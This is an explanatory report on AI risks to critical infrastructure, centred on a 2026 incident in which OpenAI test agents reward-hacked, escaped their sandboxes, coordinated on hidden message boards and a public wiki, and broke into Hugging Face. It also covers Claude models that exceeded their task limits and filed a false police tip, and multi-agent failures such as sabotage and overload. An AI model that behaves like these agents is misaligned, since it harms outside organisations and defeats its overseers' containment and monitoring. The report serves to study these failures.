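# Protecting critical infrastructure from accidental swarms of AI agents and from misuse of open-weight models

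## What are the two threats, and what do they threaten?

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would quickly harm a society, mainly power, water, finance and the software they run on. AI threatens these services in two ways. Many AI systems working at the same time can do damage that nobody intended, and someone who wants to cause harm can download a capable model and use it without being monitored.

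An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps. An accidental swarm is a set of agents whose combined activity produces an effect that no person intended. The agents sometimes coordinate, but they don't have to. Suppose several thousand firms each use an agent to pay invoices through the same clearing service. The service slows down, payments time out, and every agent sends its request again. The repeat requests then stop the service completely. No firm did anything wrong, and each could see only its own share of the traffic.

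Suppose an intruder wants to disrupt a town's water company but knows little about the machinery that runs its pumps. The intruder downloads an open-weight model, runs it on a computer at home and relies on it for the missing expertise. The model's developer never learns of this. Security specialists told Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, that AI has cut the time and skill an attacker needs to understand specialised equipment and exploit existing weaknesses, though it has not fundamentally changed how hackers get into utilities.

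Either kind of trouble can spread from one service to another because the services depend on one another. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how a fault in the radio network a grid company uses to monitor its equipment could force a large generator offline. The resulting imbalance could black out a wide area, which would then disrupt water treatment and gas production. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads others or gives them false information until they fail too.

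### Agents, weights and who can switch them off

An AI agent is built on a general-purpose model of the kind behind a chatbot. The model alone only turns an input into an output. Developers add software that gives it tools, such as a browser, a command line or a memory, and feeds the result of each action back to it so that it can select the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that uses such tools to pursue goals with little or no human oversight, and includes handing work to other agents among its possible actions. A person usually reads a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, whereas an agent may have placed an order or changed a setting before anyone sees its mistake.

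Agents are spreading quickly, and safety practice has not kept up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and common safety standards. It also cites research in which agents complied with harmful requests more often than the same models did as chatbots.

A model's learning is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network influence one another. Training adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good. According to Bengio and colleagues, training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. But anyone who has the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without training it again.

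The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and users can reach the model only through the developer's service. The developer can therefore keep records of requests, look for signs of misuse, ban accounts, and fix a flaw for all users at once. These controls are imperfect. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used its closed model, Claude, for espionage. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* counts the case as a failure of the company's monitoring.

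An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The term is narrower than "open source", since most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. Requests to a downloaded copy do not pass through the developer's servers. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, lists rate limits, access controls and monitoring among the measures that a user bypasses by running the model independently. Tracing an attack to a particular model also becomes hard. Sites that host models can take one down, which hinders casual users, but they cannot retrieve the copies that people already have. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards, such as its trained refusals, more easily than those of a closed model.

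Open-weight models can still be worth releasing despite these risks. They let researchers and poorer organisations work with models they could not afford to train, and they let a company keep sensitive data on its own machines, which a utility might well want. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) calls it critical that trusted developers supply open-weight models, because a model from an untrusted source may behave maliciously even when it runs locally.

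### The office and the plant

A utility's office network, or information technology (IT), handles email, billing and records, while its operational technology (OT) monitors and controls physical equipment. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. At a water tower, for instance, a sensor measures the water level, and a controller compares the reading with a target and starts or stops a pump. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that operates equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Some loops repeat every few milliseconds, and many run with hardly any human involvement. Operators in a control centre supervise these loops, watching readings from many sites and changing the targets from a screen.

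Operational technology (OT), the systems that run a plant, was for a long time largely separate from the office network. It used specialised hardware with its own protocols, and outsiders had few ways to reach it. Cheap standard networking has since replaced much of that, as managers want to see production figures from their desks and engineers and equipment suppliers want to make repairs remotely. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other departments, warns that connecting OT to office systems gives attackers more routes in. It presumably does the same for a stray AI agent, since an agent with broad access to the office network starts from much the same place as an intruder who has broken into it.

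Some operators are also putting AI into the plant itself. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* warns of models that drift from the process they represent and of AI that bypasses safety procedures, both of which can happen without an attacker.

What makes the plant such an awkward place to defend is the pace at which anyone can change it. The guide from NIST sets out the typical differences from office systems:

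| | Office IT | Operational technology |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | Confidential and accurate data | Human safety, then the physical process |
| Lifetime of components | 3 to 5 years | 10 to 15 years, sometimes over 20 |
| Restarting a machine | Usually acceptable | Often unacceptable |
| Software updates | Prompt, often automatic | After thorough testing, often in an outage planned days or weeks ahead |
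| Technical support | Many possible suppliers | Often a single vendor |

An office can often fix a newly discovered software flaw overnight, but a flaw in a plant's PLC may remain for a long time. The vendor first has to write a patch, which it may not do for a product it stopped supporting years ago. The vendor and the operator must both test the patch, and then the operator has to interrupt equipment that people rely on around the clock to install it. CISA recommends testing on a separate system but acknowledges that this can cost too much. Even actively scanning for weaknesses risks stopping many old devices. Where a quick fix is impossible, CISA advises isolating the device and monitoring it more closely.

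The work also needs specialists, who are scarce. The Department of Defense's *ZT for OT Activities and Outcomes* notes that OT requires specialised engineering knowledge, and that ordinary IT security methods can be ineffective or even dangerous there. A small water company therefore cannot rely on an office security firm alone. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that many operators are short of both staff and money, but gives no figures.

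Sabin adds that industrial equipment can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. This bears on both threats because the equipment responds to the commands it receives, regardless of the intent behind them. A lost agent that queries every device it can reach could therefore cause some of the same trouble as a hostile one.

Finance and software services run mostly on ordinary IT, which their operators can usually repair faster. Their exposure comes more from how many customers depend on the same few payment systems and software suppliers. A fault there can reach all of those customers before anyone has diagnosed it.

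### How the threats differ

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. An attack with a downloaded model is malicious use. An accidental swarm is harder to classify, because every agent in it may be working as designed while the harm comes from their combination. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that safety often fails to carry over from individual agents to groups. A group can lack a safe property that all its members have, or have a dangerous capability that none of them has. If that is right, testing agents one at a time gives only weak assurance that a thousand of them will be safe together. ekr holds that models can cause serious damage without an adversary, but that an adversary raises the risk, since an attacker who can feed input to a model can provoke its misbehaviour on purpose.

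The company that launched an accidental swarm can stop it by withdrawing the agents' access or turning off the machines they run on, but noticing the swarm in time is harder. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI didn't notice for days. The agents in a swarm may also have different owners. In the invoice example, each firm can halt only its own agent, and the clearing service may be the only party able to recognise what is happening.

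Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can disable every copy. A utility can shut out an intruder who uses the model, and the police may eventually seize the intruder's computer, but another intruder can use another copy.

The two threats leave evidence in different places. An accidental swarm leaves traces in the records of its owners and of the services it uses, such as a jump in requests, the same action repeated by many agents, or an agent working on something outside its task. Usually nothing is trying to hide these traces, though Anderson reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case set up a concealed message board. The developer of a downloaded model has no records of its use, so the main place to look for misuse is the victim's network, where a competent intruder will try to avoid detection. Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin told Sabin that agents can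 already scout a network without necessarily setting off alerts. Old control equipment makes detection harder because it often logs very little. But CISA points out that plant networks change little from day to day, so an unusual command should stand out if somebody is looking.

Some defences therefore work against only one of the threats. An owner who wants well-behaved agents can cap how many run at once, restrict what each may touch and require a person's approval for risky steps. An attacker won't follow these rules, so the utility has to do most of the work of defending against a downloaded model. It has to keep its controllers off the public internet, tighten its logins and put barriers between its office and plant networks. Those barriers, and the ability to run the equipment by hand, help whether or not anyone intends harm, which seems a good reason for an operator with little money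 to start with them.

### The mixed case

The two threats meet when someone deliberately deploys a swarm of agents built on open-weight models. The attacker gains the swarm's numbers and persistence, and no other owner can call it off. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber-weapons for military use create a credible path to catastrophe. Less formidable versions may already exist. The Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, in *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), reports that attackers in July 2026 used a group of agents to break into government systems and at least seven energy companies and steal data. It describes the agent software as open source, but the model inside may not have been open-weight. It also reports that OpenAI's specialists expect attackers to deploy and refine swarms on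 purpose.

A deliberate swarm can also have accidental effects. Intruders who want only to copy files might release agents that disrupt a pump controller, causing a town to lose water pressure.

This overlap is one reason people often discuss the threats together. Anderson discusses the unplanned Hugging Face break-in alongside the planned espionage campaign because in both cases groups of agents exposed the limits of safety measures designed for single agents. Axios treats the break-in as a warning to utilities, banks and hospitals, reasoning that as capable models spread, others may be able to do on purpose what one company's agents did by accident. The strength of that reasoning depends on how far open-weight models lag behind, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own models, which outsiders could not download.

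## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

Several hundred of OpenAI's agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The agents were looking for a way to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack another company.

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI runs tests like this to find out how dangerous a model could be, so it switches off some of the safeguards included in the versions it sells. It relies instead on sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to contain the agents' actions.

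### From a note in May to a break-in in July

The problem began during training, two months before the break-in. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to May 12, when an agent that needed an inaccessible file left a note asking other agents for it on an internal service that supplied software to many sandboxes. Other agents found the note the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the internet access in late May, but the people who later led the security response did not know about the message board.

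On June 26, agents gained administrator rights over the software service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced the alert to agents using the message board, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The agents kept sending heavy traffic, and late on July 4 their combined activity took the service down. OpenAI reports no attempt by the agents to stop the service, which they needed themselves, so the outage is a small example of damage by an accidental swarm.

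OpenAI took the service offline on July 5, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used to gain administrator rights. It then rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board. These changes did nothing about the agents' tendency to look for security holes and tell each other about them. Testing resumed on July 7. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that the research model behind most of these agents had been trained while the first board existed.

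On July 8 the agents bypassed their isolation again, set up a new board and reached the internet. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access in several parts of its computing system. They also copied four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data.

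The attack faded partly by luck. Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, suspect that an unrelated process killed them. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 with help from a Chinese open-weight model (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

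Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to the company's own network, and on July 19 they gained administrator access to a group of research computers. An alert about that activity led OpenAI to stop the tests. OpenAI connected the two cases and told Hugging Face on July 20, then told the public on July 21.

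The agents harmed software companies but no power or water services. Hugging Face lost private data and, for a while, control of some of its servers. OpenAI lost its internal software service and had to rebuild the research computers. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company, and stored material for the attack in someone's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

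### What outside investigators found

Two reports on the incident came out on August 26. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's own report is 37 pages long, and an analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that study AI risks, is 91 pages long. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood wrote the analysis.

The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI gave them the main message board's contents, over 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the notes a model writes while it reasons. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

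OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the board, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model. The others ran on a version of OpenAI's publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections against hacking.

Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the board. When one agent showed on July 11 that it could extract private data from Hugging Face, the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Some agents specialised and others gave orders. Wijk and colleagues estimate that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful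 to the group.

The investigators believe the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability would have managed, even with much more time. If they are right, this supports Anderson's claim that a group can have a dangerous capability that none of its members has. However, they based this judgement on reading the transcripts, and nobody has compared the results with those of agents that really were isolated and had the same problem.

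They also report that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked and how to fool it, rather than to get the answers, as is commonly said. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags without attacking Hugging Face.

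The investigation has several limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It concentrated on July 7 to 13 and did not cover the events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although the authors say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Tracing 100 random messages back to their writers suggested that the transcripts covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

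The bigger difficulty was that there was too much text for three people to read. They gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained results that the agents had faked as an experiment. The fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but they might have missed subtler ones. The message counts come largely from simple text searches and are probably more reliable than the accounts of why particular agents acted as they did.

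### Why the agents did it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns, starting with reward hacking. Training rewards a model when its work passes a check and makes whatever it did to pass more likely next time, including cheating. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got hold of the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI also reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on.

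The second pattern is persistence. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep going for a long time, which helps with problems that are hard but solvable. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that looked for another way were evidently those stuck on hopeless tasks. It is unclear whether the cause was the hopelessness of the tasks or the time spent on them, since OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to end up on the board.

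The share of impossible tasks may be higher than OpenAI's 22%. The test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be attacked through the intended flaw. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted correct flags no matter how an agent had obtained them.

The third pattern OpenAI describes is unauthorised communication. The company trains its models to divide work with other agents through an official tool, and it thinks the habit carried over to situations where the tool was switched off. In the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed fairly level, but more serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

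Agents also took on goals from one another. One agent was about to run unauthorised commands on Hugging Face's systems but stopped, noting that its instructions did not cover a real company. Another agent then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as permission and ran the commands.

Some agents refused to take part. One read the board, called what was happening "clearly unethical" and left. When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would manipulate a real person. A few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI does not say how many agents refused, but the participation rate of over 90% suggests that refusals were rare among agents that stayed on the board. Many of those that joined had also recognised in their notes that the attack was outside their task.

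OpenAI also blames its own precautions. It had a system for monitoring chains of thought but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans, but OpenAI made the estimate after improving the system with the incident in mind. OpenAI has since made such monitoring compulsory when training and testing its more capable models, among other remedies.

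### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents also seem to have used at least one public website as a message board. In early September, researchers described many posts on DSEwiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks, posted using 3,700 names that the agents had given themselves. The posts included test answers and ideas for getting out of the sandbox. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* cites a Reuters figure of more than 15,000 edits, which may reflect a different way of counting.

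According to the researchers' timeline, as set out by the software developer Simon Willison, the first posts on DSEwiki date from May 24. A human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned up on June 2, so The Next Web's report that nobody noticed until late August can only be true of their origin. The busiest week, which began on June 16, had about 13,000 edits. When the moderator deleted pages in alphabetical order, the agents made copies with names that would put them last.

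The posters were probably OpenAI agents, as they called themselves. The name proves little on its own, but the dates fit, because OpenAI's own chronology shows that agents had unauthorised internet access by May 26. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking" and had not seen the researchers' report before publication, but neither statement denies that the agents were its own. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, treats the link as established and criticises the company for not disclosing it.

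The evidence for other sites is much weaker. Volunteers have found probable agent posts on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, that much of the activity lacks independent confirmation, and that most of the sites have no known link to any company.

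### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's Claude models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four cases during hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Each of the four cases involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done.

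Claude's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation only partly explains these cases. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but attacked anyway. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on while testing the same model. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

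On October 9 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes milder behaviour, much of it outside hacking tests. It sorts the cases into four groups: Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind an access control or a fee, and got round the limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, but it briefed the White House and notified each agency. It withheld the names of the organisations, partly to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders cannot check its assessment of the impact. Anthropic has also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits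 During Internal Tests* (2026).

One case became public in more detail. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came across a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It submitted a tip through the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later and criticised the company for the delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

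Anthropic calls most of the October cases "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it could not complete a task as given. OpenAI identified much the same trait in its own agents. Because the two companies train their models separately, it is harder to attribute the Hugging Face incident to one badly trained model.

### Lost control, a normal accident or a flawed test?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It believes that, unless developers take proper precautions, capable agents can now get past technical controls and do dangerous things that no human directed. *A big week for AI denialism*, published in the technology newsletter Platformer, complains that few people seem ready to acknowledge what the incident implies. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

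Others suspected that OpenAI was promoting its models. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that the company's first announcement was more public relations than admission of fault. A company that sells AI does benefit if people think its models are powerful. But Hutchins was commenting in July, before Wijk and colleagues had read the agents' messages, and their findings leave little doubt that the attack was real and that the agents organised it. Hugging Face, which had no reason to flatter OpenAI, also confirmed the intrusion, though its engineer Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously.

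A more substantial doubt is whether the incident is good evidence of how AI agents behave in normal use. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. When OpenAI repeated the test with the standing instructions and surrounding software that its customers get, the models' tendency to compromise outside systems fell more than 100-fold. On this reading, the agents escaped largely because OpenAI had removed their safeguards.

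The result is encouraging, but OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary, and a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when so many agents are running. If one agent in a hundred would misbehave without safeguards and one in ten thousand with them, about three of 30,000 agents would still misbehave. A single agent's note was enough to start the main message board, though the board might never have grown with so few agents willing to answer. The argument also applies better to the hacking tests than to the false police tip, which came from a model doing ordinary tasks on ordinary websites.

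The incident also partly fits what the sociologist Charles Perrow called a "normal accident". Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so closely linked, that small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one before anyone understands what is happening. An unsolvable test, a shared software service and a habit learned in training were each fairly harmless alone, and few people would have predicted what they did together. But the incident unfolded too slowly to fit Perrow's description well. OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sightings in late May and the break-in, with an alert on June 27 and an outage on July 4 in between. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have triggered an earlier response, which makes the accident look preventable.

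Whether OpenAI lost control of its agents depends on what "lost control" means. For about twelve days in July, the agents ran on the internet without the company understanding what they were doing. Once it understood, it was able to stop the tests within about a day. Shutting down the models behind the agents took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had stopped all work involving that family of research models, but on July 29 it found another version still running.

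## How can agents that each act sensibly bring down a shared system?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had strayed from their task, but a shared system can also fail when every agent using it does its own job competently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys how groups of agents go wrong, and four of the mechanisms it discusses seem most relevant to infrastructure. Agents can collectively overcorrect a problem, exhaust a shared resource, make the same mistake at the same time, or pass bad information to one another.

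The best-documented large failures of this kind come from programs that follow fixed rules. Apart from small cases such as the July 4 outage at OpenAI, the evidence about AI agents comes mostly from experiments. It is still a projection that agents will cause failures on the same scale.

### Too many agents fixing one problem

Suppose an online service is short of 100 units of computing capacity. Several agents notice the shortfall, and each orders enough to fill half of it. Two agents fill it exactly. Three agents order 150 units in total, a surplus of 50. Each then cancels half of the surplus, which removes 75 units and leaves the service short by 25. The error halves each round and soon becomes negligible. Five agents order 250 units and then cancel 375, which leaves the service short by 225, more than twice the original shortfall.

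If n agents each correct a fraction k of the gap in every round, their combined correction is nk times the gap. The rest carries over to the next round:

new gap = (1 − nk) × old gap

The gap shrinks only when nk lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.5, it develops as follows (a minus sign means a surplus):

| Agents | Multiplier | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
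| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 100 | −50 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 100 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 5 | −1.5 | 100 | −150 | 225 | −337.5 |

The agents follow the same rule in every row. A developer who tested one alone would see a rather cautious program that halves the error each time. This is a simple case of Anderson's point that safe agents can make an unsafe group. He also cites a theoretical result by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that agents which each accept correction from people can form a group that does not. In the capacity example, a hundred agents would be safe only if each corrected less than 2% of the gap, and an agent that doesn't know how many others are at work cannot know what fraction is safe.

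The formula simplifies by assuming that all the agents act at the same instant, see the gap perfectly, correct the same fraction of it and never learn. Taking turns would remove the problem. If each of the five agents saw the effect of the previous one's order before placing its own, the gap would fall to about 3% of its original size in one round. Real supplies also run out before the swings can grow forever, and agents might notice the swings or talk to each other. But delay makes the system less stable. If the agents act on readings that are one round old, nk has to stay below 1 for the gap to close, and the swings grow with even three agents.

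Ordinary programs have produced loops of this kind. Hammond and colleagues describe two pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other's prices in 2011 until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million. In SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026), Joe Vaccaro of the network company Cisco forecasts a more serious version with AI agents. In his scenario, one agent adds database capacity, another removes it to save money, a third redirects traffic, and the database goes down within two minutes. Vaccaro wants companies to monitor how their agents interact, and his division sells products for doing this.

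Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without being told about one another. The agents soon took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction and began sabotaging each other's work. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model. With the recent Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with two older models ended with one agent locking the others out or were never settled. But in some of the runs with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out before they made peace, and on a live service that might have caused damage before the truce.

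### Exhausting a shared resource

Agents that share a limited resource can overwhelm it even when they agree on what it is for. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests, or about one in 20,000. Asking more often is a reasonable way for one agent to get ahead, but it stops working once they all do it. Anthropic does not say how many agents were in that run, so it is unclear how many it takes to produce this behaviour.

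*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) cites similar failures on the open internet. So many programs were downloading training data for language models at once that they accidentally took down some small code-hosting sites. These crawlers are probably closer to ordinary automation than to agents.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested whether more capable agents share a resource better. Seven agents repeatedly chose whether to use a resource with room for one to six of them. Each agent ran a very small language model and saw how many agents had tried to use the resource in recent rounds, but not its capacity. If there was room for everyone who tried, they each scored a point and the others each lost one. If too many tried, the resource overloaded and the scores were reversed. Johnson ran each of the main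 settings 20 times, for 500 rounds each time.

Groups that mixed different models and learned from experience hardly ever overloaded the resource when it had room for more than about half of the agents. When there was less room, the same features made overload more common. With room for only one agent, the most elaborate groups, whose members could also form factions, overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time.

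This result is weaker evidence against capable agents than the paper's title suggests. The simple group that did best under scarcity chose by coin flips, with odds that Johnson had set to match the capacity. When there was room for one, each of the seven agents had a one-in-seven chance of trying. Such a group overloads the resource about 26% of the time, but it does this well only because its odds were set in advance to fit the capacity. The models are also tiny by current standards, because Johnson wanted to represent those that might run inside a car or a medical device. The experiment is better support for his advice to compare capacity with the number of agents before deployment than for the idea that intelligence does harm.

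Johnson cites tests of the same game with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the larger models did worse. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also finds that language-model agents coordinate no better than simple baselines. It draws on an old puzzle about a bar that is worth visiting only when it isn't crowded. If all the customers reason alike, they all go one night and all stay home the next, so the bar is always too full or too empty.

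Groups of agents can fail by using too little of a shared resource or too much. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports groups that left capacity idle. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents represented households that produce spare electricity by day and need it at night. Each had the goal of maintaining its own supply, and none was instructed to protect the shared reserve. The experiment examines a failure in which the agents draw the reserve below a sustainable level, leaving less for all of them later. Restraint would have served each agent's own goal, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result.

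These groups are small. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* studies larger ones by asking each model once for a strategy and then playing the strategies against each other. This takes far fewer model calls than consulting the model in every round, but it misses that an agent in the real world could change its strategy partway through.

### Making the same mistake at once

Hammond and colleagues point out that because leading models are so expensive to train, a small number of them may end up running a great many agents. Those agents could share the same weaknesses. Suppose a hundred agents each have a 1% chance of misreading an unusual situation. If their errors are independent, one agent will get it wrong on average, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. If the agents are perfect copies in identical circumstances, there is a 99% chance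 that none of them gets it wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but a backup agent, or a second agent that checks the first, is useful only if its errors are at least partly independent of the first agent's.

Copies of one model behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a shared programming project, 18 of them gave their separate versions of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly chose the same title for their first story, with no guidance on the subject. These matches were harmless. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude, but it still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

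Anderson adds that something in a shared environment could make many agents misbehave at once. For example, if a widely used website or code repository contains material that makes one agent misbehave, every similar agent that reads it may do the same.

Using a variety of models is more useful where a service depends on its agents not all failing together, but it can cause failures where they need to act the same way. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 to make way for ambulances by moving to the right, as in the United States, and another to move to the left, following an Indian convention. In 40 simulated encounters, the two failed to clear a path 31 times, compared with 2 failures for versions without this training. The test is artificial because the researchers trained the models to disagree, but it suggests that agents from different companies need common rules wherever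 a service depends on their all doing the same thing.

### Passing on bad information

Agents often act on what other agents tell them, and small errors can add up as information passes from one to the next. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer ten factual questions about each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers at each step, which would be easy to overlook in a test of a single rewrite. Newer models would probably do better, and some of the loss must come from the instructions, because an article rewritten as a joke tends to lose detail.

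Anthropic tested whether agents notice that a source is unreliable. An agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four sources, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so comparing them could reveal which source was lying. As Anthropic raised the rate of lies, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the weaker Sonnet models dropped to about 62%.

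Making agents more suspicious is only a partial remedy. In another experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that only one agent knew favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups running other models only 17 to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The agents in this experiment needed to trust a lone colleague more. Anthropic concludes that making agents more or less trusting in general would fix one problem and worsen the other.

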